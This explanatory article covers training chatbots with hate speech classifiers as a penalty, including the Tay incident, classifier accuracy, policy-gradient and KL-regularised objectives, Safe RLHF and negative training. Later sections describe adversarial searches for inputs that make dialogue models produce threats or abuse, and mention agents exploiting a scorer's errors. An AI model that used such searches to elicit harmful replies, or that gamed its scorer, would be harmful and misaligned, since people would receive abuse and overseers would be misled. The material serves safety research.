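# Hate speech classifiers as a training penalty against harmful chatbot replies

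## What is the problem, and what does a hate speech classifier do?

A conversational agent is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to attack people for belonging to a group. Publishers and platforms use detectors of abusive text to moderate what people post, but a developer can also use a hate speech classifier to train a conversational agent. The developer applies a classifier penalty, which lowers the agent's reward during training whenever the classifier scores its reply as hateful.

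The best-known example of the failure that such a penalty aims to prevent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the messages that people sent it. According to *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), it at first only repeated the abuse that trolls typed, but soon produced abuse unprompted. It sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

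Agents that learn from data, unlike older chatbots with scripted lines, hold no list of answers. Given an input x, which is the conversation so far, the agent assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible reply y. It builds that probability up one word at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first word of the reply, y₂ the second, and so on. The agent answers by picking a reply from this distribution. A harmful mapping is an input together with a harmful reply that the agent is likely to give to it. The definition requires the reply to be likely because almost any string of words has at least a tiny probability, so any agent of this kind could give a hateful reply. Training can change how probable such replies are.

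A reply that is harmless on its own can also be harmful because of the message it answers. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that answers a hateful statement with "I agree with you!"

### Where harmful mappings come from

A chatbot can learn to give harmful replies even to users who mean no harm. Developers train it on real conversations by raising the probability it gives to the reply a person wrote. This training counts every human reply as correct, so when a person answered with a slur, the chatbot becomes more likely to produce that slur.

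Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, measured how much of this material was in the data that dialogue agents of the time learned from. They ran a hate speech detector over four commonly used dialogue collections. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had built the detector from labelled tweets in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues then trained two neural dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection. VHRED adds a random component to HRED for each whole utterance. They gave both models conversations from the Twitter validation set and ran the detector over the replies.

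| Text | Flagged as hate speech | Flagged as offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 31,122 (0.63%) | 179,075 (3.63%) |
| Reddit Politics | 482,876 (2.38%) | 912,055 (4.50%) |
| Cornell Movie Dialogue | 2,020 (0.66%) | 6,953 (2.28%) |
| Ubuntu Dialogue (technical support) | 503 (0.01%) | 4,661 (0.13%) |
| HRED replies, stochastic sampling | 4,889 (0.65%) | 30,480 (4.06%) |
| VHRED replies, stochastic sampling | 3,494 (0.47%) | 26,981 (3.60%) |
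| HRED replies, beam search | 38 (0.01%) | 1,607 (0.21%) |
| VHRED replies, beam search | 466 (0.06%) | 3,010 (0.48%) |

When HRED generated messages by stochastic sampling, the detector flagged 0.65% of them as hate speech, almost exactly the rate in HRED's training data (0.63%). At that rate, an agent that sent as many messages as Tay did would post about 650 that the detector would flag. The choice of corpus also matters, because political talk on Reddit had nearly four times Twitter's rate and technical support had almost none.

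The last two rows are for the same model, HRED, with the same probabilities, yet the rate drops to 0.01% with beam search. Only the method of picking a reply differs. Stochastic sampling draws each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial replies at every step and ends with the most probable complete one it has found. Henderson and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise because the most probable reply is usually bland. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* that dull, repetitive text was a common fault of models that learned by imitation. Hateful replies would then be less probable, so sampling would sometimes produce them and beam search mostly wouldn't. If so, the harmful mappings are still in the model, and beam search only keeps them from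 showing up in most replies.

People also expose harmful mappings deliberately, by writing inputs designed to get a chosen reply from an agent that behaves acceptably in ordinary conversation.

### From labelled tweets to a score

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for hateful words and phrases listed on the website Hatebase. They paid crowd workers to sort about 25,000 of the resulting tweets into hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, and neither. At least three people read each tweet and the majority decided its label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets. The program then turned each tweet into numbers that describe features such as its words and short word sequences, their parts of speech, a sentiment score and the number of hashtags. It used logistic regression, a formula that weighs such numbers and returns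 a probability between 0 and 1, to compute a probability for each of the three classes, and chose the class with the highest probability.

Many classifiers return a single score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as hateful. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more hate speech but also flags more harmless text, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

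Davidson and colleagues report an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for the hate class alone the figures are 0.44 and 0.61. Crowd workers labelled 5% of the tweets, about 1,240, as hate speech. At the hate-class precision and recall, the detector finds about 760 of them, misses about 480, and wrongly flags about 960 other tweets. The overall figures are higher because 76% of the tweets fell into the offensive class, where the detector does much better.

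The percentages in the table are therefore rough. They may be rougher than the arithmetic implies, because Davidson and colleagues tested their detector on tweets they had picked because they contained suspect words. Hate speech is presumably rarer in everyday dialogue, so false positives would make up a larger share of what the detector flags. The match between HRED and its training data is probably more reliable than either percentage on its own, since the same detector, with the same faults, produced both.

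The Ubuntu corpus shows how such a fault arises. In its technical-support chats about an operating system, "killing a process" means stopping a running program, but the detector, trained on tweets, flagged the phrase. Henderson and colleagues corrected the count with a script, so the 503 in the table is what remained afterwards. That correction is adequate for a measurement, but in training, an agent that gave correct technical advice would already have been penalized.

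### Hate speech, offensive language, toxicity

Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They distinguish it from offensive language because people also use highly offensive words in many other ways, such as when quoting rap lyrics. Toxicity is different from both. The most widely used toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is "likely to make people leave a ...". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines this definition at length.

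Text can be toxic without being hate speech, and the reverse is also true. A crude insult about someone's driving is toxic but isn't hate speech. A calmly worded claim that some ethnic group has no right to live in a country is hate speech, yet a toxicity classifier may well miss it. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. They also found that researchers often ask a question about hate speech and then answer it with a toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. They used toxicity scores because those were available, which is also why much of the evidence on classifier penalties concerns toxicity.

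Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective's toxicity score is the model's confidence that a text is toxic. The score assumes that half of all texts are toxic, which is not true of any real conversation. It does not measure severity or agreement among annotators, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would object, or that the text is worse than one scored 0.6. Researchers then treat texts above some threshold, often 0.7, as toxic, and often do not report the threshold. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

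### Guard models

A developer who wanted a classifier today would probably start with a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe across many kinds of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the open versions back to Llama Guard, from 2023. Davidson's 2017 program uses only the features of a single tweet, while a guard model can process a reply together with the conversation that led to it. It therefore has the information needed to identify when "I agree with you!" is harmful.

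Hate speech is only a small part of what these models detect. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists 13 categories in its instructions to the model, from violence to intellectual property, including "Hate Speech & Discrimination". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models, puts hate speech under "Unethical Acts", along with insults, stereotypes, extremism and several other things. A verdict of "unsafe" alone could therefore refer to many kinds of harmful content. A developer who wants to penalise hate speech in particular also needs the category, and even that may be too broad.

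The source of the definition of harm has also changed. In a 2017 detector, the labels fixed the definition. Some guard models, such as Llama Guard, take it from a written policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. This is convenient, but two developers using the same guard model may be penalising different things.

Guard models still make many mistakes. The usual measure of their performance is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. In the Qwen team's own tests on seven sets of English replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 83.7. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Llama Guard 3's scores ranged from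 45.2 to 89.8 across the sets. These figures combine all kinds of harm, so they don't show how well either model detects hate speech.

Developers still have to choose a threshold, but with Qwen3Guard they do it by deciding how to treat a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Neither mode is clearly more accurate, since the people who labelled the two sets seem to have used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

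The classifier's size matters when it is used as a penalty, because it has to score every reply the agent produces in training. Davidson's logistic regression takes almost no compute to run. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a model with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion, which can be as large as the agent being trained.

### The proposal

A developer can reuse existing hate speech classifiers to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, the classifier scores them for hate speech, and training makes the high-scoring replies less probable. No person has to read each reply, so the developer can score as many as the computing budget allows.

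An alternative is to clean the training data, which helps but changes only what the agent imitates. Dinan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. A penalty applies to what the agent says in reply to a given input, so it targets the harmful mapping from inputs to replies.

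In 2017 Henderson and colleagues described all the parts of a classifier penalty, but they did not combine them into a method, and they tested none of their suggestions. After measuring the corpora, they recommended changing the data, perhaps with the detectors they had just used, or using "other methods which augment the training objective of conversational models". For reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, they called for a reward function that discourages unsafe behaviour and places bounds on it. They also suggested that a model trained to predict unsafe replies could support a conditional guarantee of safety. Two years later Saleh and colleagues used the output of a toxicity classifier as a negative reward for a dialogue model. They believed they were the first to propose reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in open-ended conversation.

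## How does a classifier's score become a penalty in training?

Training a conversational agent means adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In ordinary training on recorded conversations, the loss is low when the agent gives a high probability to y*, the reply that a person gave to input x:

loss = −E[ log π(y* | x) ]

E stands for an average, here over the recorded conversations. π(y | x) is the earlier p(y | x), in the notation of reinforcement learning. A classifier penalty adds a second term:

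loss = −E[ log π(y* | x) ] + λ E[ c(x, y) ]

Here c(x, y) is the classifier's score, from 0 for harmless to 1 for hateful, and λ is the penalty weight. The second average is over the agent's own replies y, so this term needs inputs but no human replies. When λ is 0, training is plain imitation. A larger λ gives more weight to lowering the score relative to matching the human replies.

The expected score for an input is the average score of all possible replies, weighted by each reply's probability. There are too many replies to compute this exactly. The dialogue model that Saleh and colleagues trained, for example, had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, which allows about 10⁴³ ten-word replies. The developer instead estimates the expected score by having the agent write a few replies to each input and averaging their scores.

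### Getting a gradient from sampled words

Training uses gradients, which measure how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. They are straightforward to calculate for a human-written reply, because the text is fixed and its probability changes smoothly with the parameters.

When the reply is sampled, however, the derivative of its score doesn't show how to adjust the agent's parameters. Suppose the agent is about to describe a group of people, and gives "friendly" a probability of 0.50 and "vermin" 0.02. A small change in a parameter might move 0.02 to 0.0201, but if the agent drew "friendly", the text and its score stay the same. The score stays flat until the draw flips to another word, and then it jumps. As Saleh and colleagues put it, sampling words "does not preserve gradients". Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, add that detectors score whole texts and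 give no feedback on single words. They used Perspective API as their scorer, and an online service like that returns only a number.

The way out is that the *expected* score does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. Write ∇ for the gradient. Since ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π,

∇ Σ π(y | x) c(x, y) = Σ c(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) c(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

The last expression is again an average over replies that the agent samples, so the developer can estimate it by sampling a reply, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the reply's log probability. The classifier only has to return a number. This product is called the policy-gradient estimate, and Saleh and colleagues used its simplest version, REINFORCE.

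In practice developers subtract a baseline b from the score:

gradient estimate = (c(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)

The classifier's scores are never negative, so without a baseline each update pushes down the probability of the sampled reply, even if it is harmless. Subtracting a baseline b from the score makes replies that score above b less probable and replies that score below b more probable. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and multiplying that sum by b still gives zero.

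Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a toxicity classifier to train GPT-2, an early language model that continues a given text. Their baseline was the reward for the model's greedy continuation, which it produces by always taking the most probable next word. If the greedy text scores 0.02 for toxicity and a sampled one scores 0.95, the difference is 0.93 and the update makes the sampled text much less likely. If both score 0.02, the sample causes no update. A common alternative is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the score.

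The estimate is still noisy, and the chatbot learns only from replies that come up in sampling. At the rate that Henderson and colleagues measured for HRED with stochastic sampling, a thousand samples would include six or seven flagged replies. With beam search there would usually be none to penalise. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words come up more often. Like Faal and colleagues, it also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that guards against one bad batch by removing the gain from changing a word's probability by more than a set fraction in a single update. Both set that fraction at 10%. Lu and colleagues avoid the policy gradient by sorting samples by score and training on them with an ordinary language-modelling loss.

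Another method, called continuous relaxation, gives the classifier a blend of all the words, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one sampled word. The score then changes smoothly with the agent's parameters. This method requires a neural classifier whose internals the developer can access and whose vocabulary matches the agent's. Because the classifier was trained on real sentences, its scores for these blends may not be meaningful.

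### The KL term

Developers usually apply the penalty to an agent that has already learned from human replies. They keep a frozen copy of it, π₀, and add a cost for moving away from that copy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

with the average over replies that the agent in training samples. The quantity to minimise becomes

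λ E[ c(x, y) ] + β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term replaces the human replies as the way to keep the agent talking sensibly. Some developers use both. Dai and colleagues used a KL term and also kept training their agent on the 52,000 example instructions and answers from its initial training.

There are two reasons to include the KL term. The more familiar one, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an agent trained only on a learned score may exploit the scorer's errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the term would be necessary even if the scorer made no errors. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text scores best. A chatbot trained with a hate penalty might then reply "I don't know" to everything. The paper cites work on dialogue, translation and summarisation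 in which text became less fluent and more repetitive in this way.

Korbak and colleagues object to this collapse because the spread of probabilities also measures the model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor. They accept that there is a case for allowing it, since an agent needs only one good reply to a given input. That case is even weaker for a hate penalty, because the reply with the lowest hate score needn't be a good answer.

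Developers usually apply the classifier's score once, after the last word of the reply, and a KL penalty at each word, equal to β times the difference between the word's two log probabilities.

### What the trained agent converges to

With the KL term in place, the best possible agent has an exact formula. For one input, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(−λ c(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

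λ E[ c(x, y) ] + β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β KL(π ‖ π\*) − β log Z(x)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the right-hand side can only be lowered by bringing π closer to π\*. A KL divergence is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this step in its proof.

The penalty multiplies the original agent's probability of giving each reply by a factor that shrinks as the score rises. At λ/β = 4, a reply that scores 1 becomes about 55 times less probable relative to a reply that scores 0, but no reply's probability falls to exactly zero. Two replies with the same score keep their original odds relative to each other, so if the classifier gives a hateful reply the same score as a harmless one, the penalty can't make the hateful reply less likely relative to the harmless one at any strength.

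Only the ratio λ/β appears in the formula. If λ is 0 or β is very large, the agent stays as it was. If λ is very large or β is close to 0, all the probability moves to the lowest-scoring reply for each input, which is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. The two weights have separate effects once the objective includes another term, such as a reward for helpfulness. Then λ sets how much the hate score counts relative to helpfulness, and β limits how far the agent changes to improve on either.

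Real training only approximates π\*, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply and no agent with finitely many parameters can match the formula exactly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. A classifier's mistakes are part of the target, so better optimisation doesn't remove them.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent's replies to some set of inputs fall into four kinds, and λ/β = 4. Explicit hate contains slurs or open abuse. Implicit hate is calmly worded, and the classifier mostly misses it. The classifier also gives fairly high scores to harmless replies that mention a group by name.

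| Kind of reply | Score c | Share before | Factor exp(−4c) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 0.95 | 4% | 0.022 | 0.11% |
| Implicit hate | 0.10 | 1% | 0.670 | 0.80% |
| Harmless mention of a group | 0.60 | 5% | 0.091 | 0.54% |
| Other | 0.02 | 90% | 0.923 | 98.6% |

To get the last column, multiply each starting share by its factor and divide by the sum of the four results, which is 0.843.

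Hateful replies fall from 5% to 0.9%, but nearly nine tenths of the remaining hate is implicit. Implicit hate falls by only a fifth, while harmless mentions of the group fall about ninefold.

The developer wouldn't see most of this from the classifier's scores. The share of replies scoring above 0.5 would drop from 9% to 0.64%. By then the agent would be giving more hateful replies than flagged ones, and about five in six flagged replies would be harmless.

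Strengthening the penalty to λ/β = 20 still leaves implicit hate at 0.22% of replies, and it reduces harmless mentions of the group to about one reply in two million.

### Choosing β

A developer can keep β fixed or adjust it during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes both options, and Faal and colleagues chose the second. They started with β at 0.1 and set a target for the KL divergence. After each update, β rose by up to 1% if the divergence was above the target and fell by up to 1% if it was below.

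Their target was 18 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The model wrote at most 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so at the target a typical token in its output would be about two and a half times as probable as under the original model. That looks like a loose limit, because removing a kind of reply that makes up half of an agent's output, and changing nothing else, gives a KL divergence of only log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The whole shift in the worked example is 0.07 nats. With a target so much higher, β would keep falling after most of the toxic text had gone, and small differences in score between harmless texts would presumably keep affecting what the model writes.

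The lowest safe value of β also depends on the scorer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models, networks trained to predict which replies people prefer. As β shrank, overall performance dropped sharply with a reward model of 13 billion parameters, but dropped less with one of 70 billion. Those models scored general quality, not hate, but the result suggests caution with a small classifier.

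The KL term may not be the best way to limit how far an agent moves from its original model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches some threshold.

### A limit in place of a price

With a fixed λ, the developer sets a price for hateful replies and finds out afterwards how many remain. It is also possible to set the limit and let training find the price:

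maximise the agent's other reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ ε

This is close to the bound on unsafe replies that Henderson and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

The standard example is Safe RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to raise the reward model's score. Dai and colleagues used a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, with positive numbers for harmful replies and negative numbers for harmless ones. The 14 categories of harm included one for hate speech and offensive language.

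The constraint at first required every reply to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible replies, so the constraint was relaxed to a limit on the average cost. In the second and third of the three rounds of training, the average had to stay below −3, well inside the harmless range.

To enforce the limit, training alternates between two updates. The agent's parameters move to raise reward minus λ times cost. Then λ moves according to how far the average is from the limit. In the notation used here, with a small step size α, the rule is

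log λ ← log λ + α λ ( average c − ε )

λ rises when the agent is over the limit, which increases the penalty for hateful replies, and falls when the agent is under it, which gives helpfulness more weight.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using the language model GPT-4 to judge the replies. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the moving λ. A fixed weight could still work as well, because fixing the weight from the start at the value where λ settles gives the same optimum, and they tested no weights between 1 and 2. The practical advantage of a moving λ is that developers don't have to find the value by trial, and it can change as the agent does.

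The average score doesn't show how much of it comes from hate, however. In the worked example, the average falls from 0.087 to 0.025, so a limit of ε = 0.025 would lead to roughly the same agent. About 80% of that final average comes from ordinary harmless replies, which score 0.02 each, and only 7% comes from hate. If the developer chose ε = 0.01, no agent could satisfy the limit, because even the most harmless replies score 0.02, and λ would keep rising throughout training. A developer should therefore check how the classifier scores plainly harmless text before choosing ε.

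Later work changes the constraint in several ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists a version that replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) raises a separate concern, that Safe RLHF has to train three models: the reward model, the cost model and the agent. A developer who uses an existing hate speech classifier as the cost model only has to train the other two.

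### Which number to use as the score

Reusing an existing detector may make the penalty less effective. Dai and colleagues tried replacing their cost model with an ordinary safety classifier's logit, the raw number it computes before converting it to a probability. The classifier was much less effective at making the agent harmless. Both learned from safe and unsafe labels, but the cost model also learned from people's judgements of which of two replies was more harmful. A plausible explanation is that these judgements taught it degrees of harm, so it could reward a bad reply for becoming less bad. The result comes from one test, with GPT-4 as the judge.

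With an ordinary classifier, the developer still has to decide between its probability and a hard label, which is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The same four kinds of reply, again at λ/β = 4, show how much this matters:

| Kind of reply | Before | Probability | Label, threshold 0.5 | Label, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 4% | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Implicit hate | 1% | 0.80% | 1.10% | 1.04% |
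| Harmless mention of a group | 5% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 5.20% |
| Other | 90% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 93.7% |

With either label, implicit hate becomes slightly more common, because it isn't penalized and gains some of the probability that other replies lose. A threshold of 0.5 penalizes harmless mentions of the group as much as slurs, while a threshold of 0.7 doesn't penalize them at all. The higher threshold looks better here only because the example scores harmless mentions at 0.60. A real classifier's scores would fall on both sides of any threshold.

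A hard label suits an absolute rule. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution gives every text with a curse a probability of zero and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. Discarding each flagged reply and drawing again would produce the same distribution.

They also show that if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the original agent conditioned on being inoffensive. Each reply's probability is then multiplied by 1 − c. In the example, hate would fall to 1.2%, and harmless mentions of the group would fall only to 2.2%. This target is attractive only if c is a true probability of hate in the agent's own replies, and Perspective's score, for example, is not.

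Some methods use a signal between a probability and a label. In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) sort the rewards into bands and add random noise within each band. The order of the bands still guides the model, but the noise makes it harder for the model to adapt to quirks in the classifier's scoring.

### One score per reply, or one per word

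A single score for the whole reply penalizes every word equally. If a polite twenty-word reply contains one slur, the update lowers the probability of all twenty words, and it takes many samples to identify the slur as the cause. Li and colleagues instead reward each word according to how much it changes the classifier's probability. This is more precise, but the classifier must score unfinished sentences.

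Word-level rewards are difficult to use in conversation because the harm may lie in an entire reply or build up over several turns. Saleh and colleagues argued that it is hard to trace such an outcome back to single choices among 20,000 words. They started from the dialogue model VHRED and applied the reward both to the words and to the model's random component for the whole utterance, so that training could change the kind of reply the model gave as well as its wording.

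### Scoring the reply alone, or with its input

The notation c(x, y) applies only if the classifier reads the input as well as the reply. Dai and colleagues' cost model read both, though only for single-turn conversations. A classifier that takes a single text, like the one Davidson and colleagues built, gives the developer only c(y), so the penalty can't make "I agree with you!" rarer specifically after hateful statements.

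If a user writes something hateful, a classifier that reads the input as well as the reply may give a high score to any reply, even a good one. Under the KL-regularised objective, this doesn't change the optimum if the input adds the same amount to every reply's score, because Z(x) absorbs that amount. A baseline like Faal and colleagues' has a similar effect on the gradient, because the score of the greedy reply to the same input includes the same amount, and subtracting that score removes it. But in the constrained form, the extra amount counts towards the average, so a batch of hateful inputs can push λ up even when the agent has answered all of them well.

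## Which inputs must the training cover?

To apply a classifier penalty, a developer needs inputs for the agent to answer during training. The obvious source is recorded conversations. If D is the distribution that the training inputs come from, the penalty is

λ E[ c(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(y | x)

Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in D. Suppose the agent always gives a hateful reply to a message that occurs in one of every million recorded conversations. That message adds 0.000001 to the average score, and a training run of 100,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of drawing it even once. If the message is never drawn, it produces no gradient. A hateful reply to a common message also produces no gradient if the agent never samples that reply during training.

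The agent may still improve on messages outside the training data, because the same parameters produce all of its replies. Training that makes a slur less probable after thousands of different messages will probably make it less probable after similar ones. But the objective doesn't guarantee this, and the developer can find out how far the improvement spreads only by testing.

### Average case and worst case

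The alternative is to train against the worst input, whichever it is:

minimise over π the value of max over x of E[ c(x, y) ]

This is a min-max objective. The inner step looks for the input with the highest expected score, and the outer step changes the agent to lower that score.

The average-case and worst-case objectives can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a hateful reply to any message. Agent B always gives a hateful reply to one particular message, which makes up one in a million messages in ordinary use, and never to any other. B is a thousand times safer on average, but A is a thousand times safer in the worst case, because anyone who knows the message that triggers B can get a hateful reply every time.

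If only well-meaning people use an agent, it is better to train for the average case. Worst-case training would focus on strings that nobody types, and might make ordinary replies worse. But a public chatbot such as Tay also gets messages from people who want it to fail, and those messages don't come from D.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because there are as many possible inputs as possible replies. Every practical method searches for bad inputs instead, and can miss some.

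### How much a clean test proves

Testing has the same limitation. Suppose a developer draws n inputs at random from D, has the agent answer each one, and finds no hateful reply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

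If a chatbot produces no hateful messages in 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that sent as many messages as Tay could still post 300 hateful ones. To get the expected number below one, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a hateful message.

The bound holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If q(x) is the share of ordinary conversations that start from input x, and h(x) is the probability of a hateful reply to it, then that input contributes q(x) h(x) to the average failure rate, so this product can't exceed p. With p at 0.3%, any message that starts less than 0.3% of conversations, which includes almost every message longer than a greeting, could get a hateful reply every time without breaking the bound. If an adversary chooses the inputs, a thousand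 random tests without a hateful reply therefore put no useful limit on how often the agent fails.

### Early searches for bad inputs

Two early papers showed that such inputs exist and that a computer can find them. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) studied small dialogue models trained on Ubuntu technical support, the Switchboard telephone conversations, and film subtitles. The first two datasets are mostly friendly. He and Glass wrote a list of 1,000 malicious sentences, such as "shut up", and searched for inputs that made each sentence as probable, word for word, as an ordinary human reply.

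The Ubuntu and Switchboard models produced none of the malicious sentences when they always chose the most probable next word. Sampling was less safe, and even a search limited to inputs that a real user might plausibly write succeeded for 19% to 61% of the sentences, depending on the model. Under a stricter test, which required every word of the sentence to be probable enough, the search succeeded for 0% to 10%.

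More than 70% of the sentences that the search triggered in the Ubuntu models under the stricter test appear nowhere in the training data, even inside longer sentences, so cleaning the data would not have prevented most of them. One triggered sentence was "i will kill you". The model had learned that "kill" is a common word from Ubuntu chats about killing processes, and it combined the word with others. The same chats had also misled the hate speech detector. He and Glass conclude that ordinary training tells a model "what to say" but not "what not to say".

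Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, got similar results without access to the model's internals. They chose target replies and searched for messages that would make a public chatbot, trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, produce something close. They counted a reply as close if its similarity to the target was above 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a match. For targets of four or more words that resembled the chatbot's usual output, they succeeded about 80% of the time or more. Sentences written by real people were harder to get. The targets were not specifically hateful, so the experiment measures how much control a user has over the chatbot's replies but gives little evidence of how often a user could make it produce hateful ones.

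### Negative training

A year after their first paper, He and Glass (2019) used the search as a defence in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. Their objective is the expected value of c(x, y) over inputs and replies, where c is 1 for an undesirable pair and 0 otherwise. This is the classifier penalty with a hard label, and they derive its gradient the same way.

In practice their method differs in one important respect: it takes the bad replies from a list instead of waiting for the agent to sample them. For each malicious sentence on the list, the procedure is:

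1. Search for an input that makes the sentence probable.
2. If the sentence passes the threshold, adjust the model to lower the probability of that sentence after that input.
3. Take one ordinary training step on a real conversation, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sentence no longer passes, then move on to the next sentence.

They went through the whole list 20 times and searched for new inputs on each pass, because a chatbot trained not to give a sentence in reply to one input may still give it in reply to others.

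Sampling would hardly ever have found these pairs. The Ubuntu model gives each word of a real human reply a typical probability of about 1 in 59, and He and Glass used that as the threshold for a hit. A four-word threat, plus the marker that ends the reply, could qualify with a total probability of only 1 in 750 million. A penalty that scores sampled replies would almost certainly never be applied to that threat. But the agent is not "likely" to give a reply this rare, so some of these hits do not count as harmful mappings. They may still matter, because a threat has many near-identical wordings whose probabilities add up.

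The researchers wrote 500 sentences for training and another 500 that they kept out of training, to test whether the effect would extend to sentences outside the training list. They also tried expanding the training list to 1,000 or 2,500 sentences with automatic paraphrases.

| Model's training data | Sentences in negative training | Hits, training list | Hits, held-out list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
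| Ubuntu | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.4 |
| Ubuntu | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| Switchboard | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
| Switchboard | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| Film subtitles | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
| Film subtitles | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| Film subtitles | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.1 |

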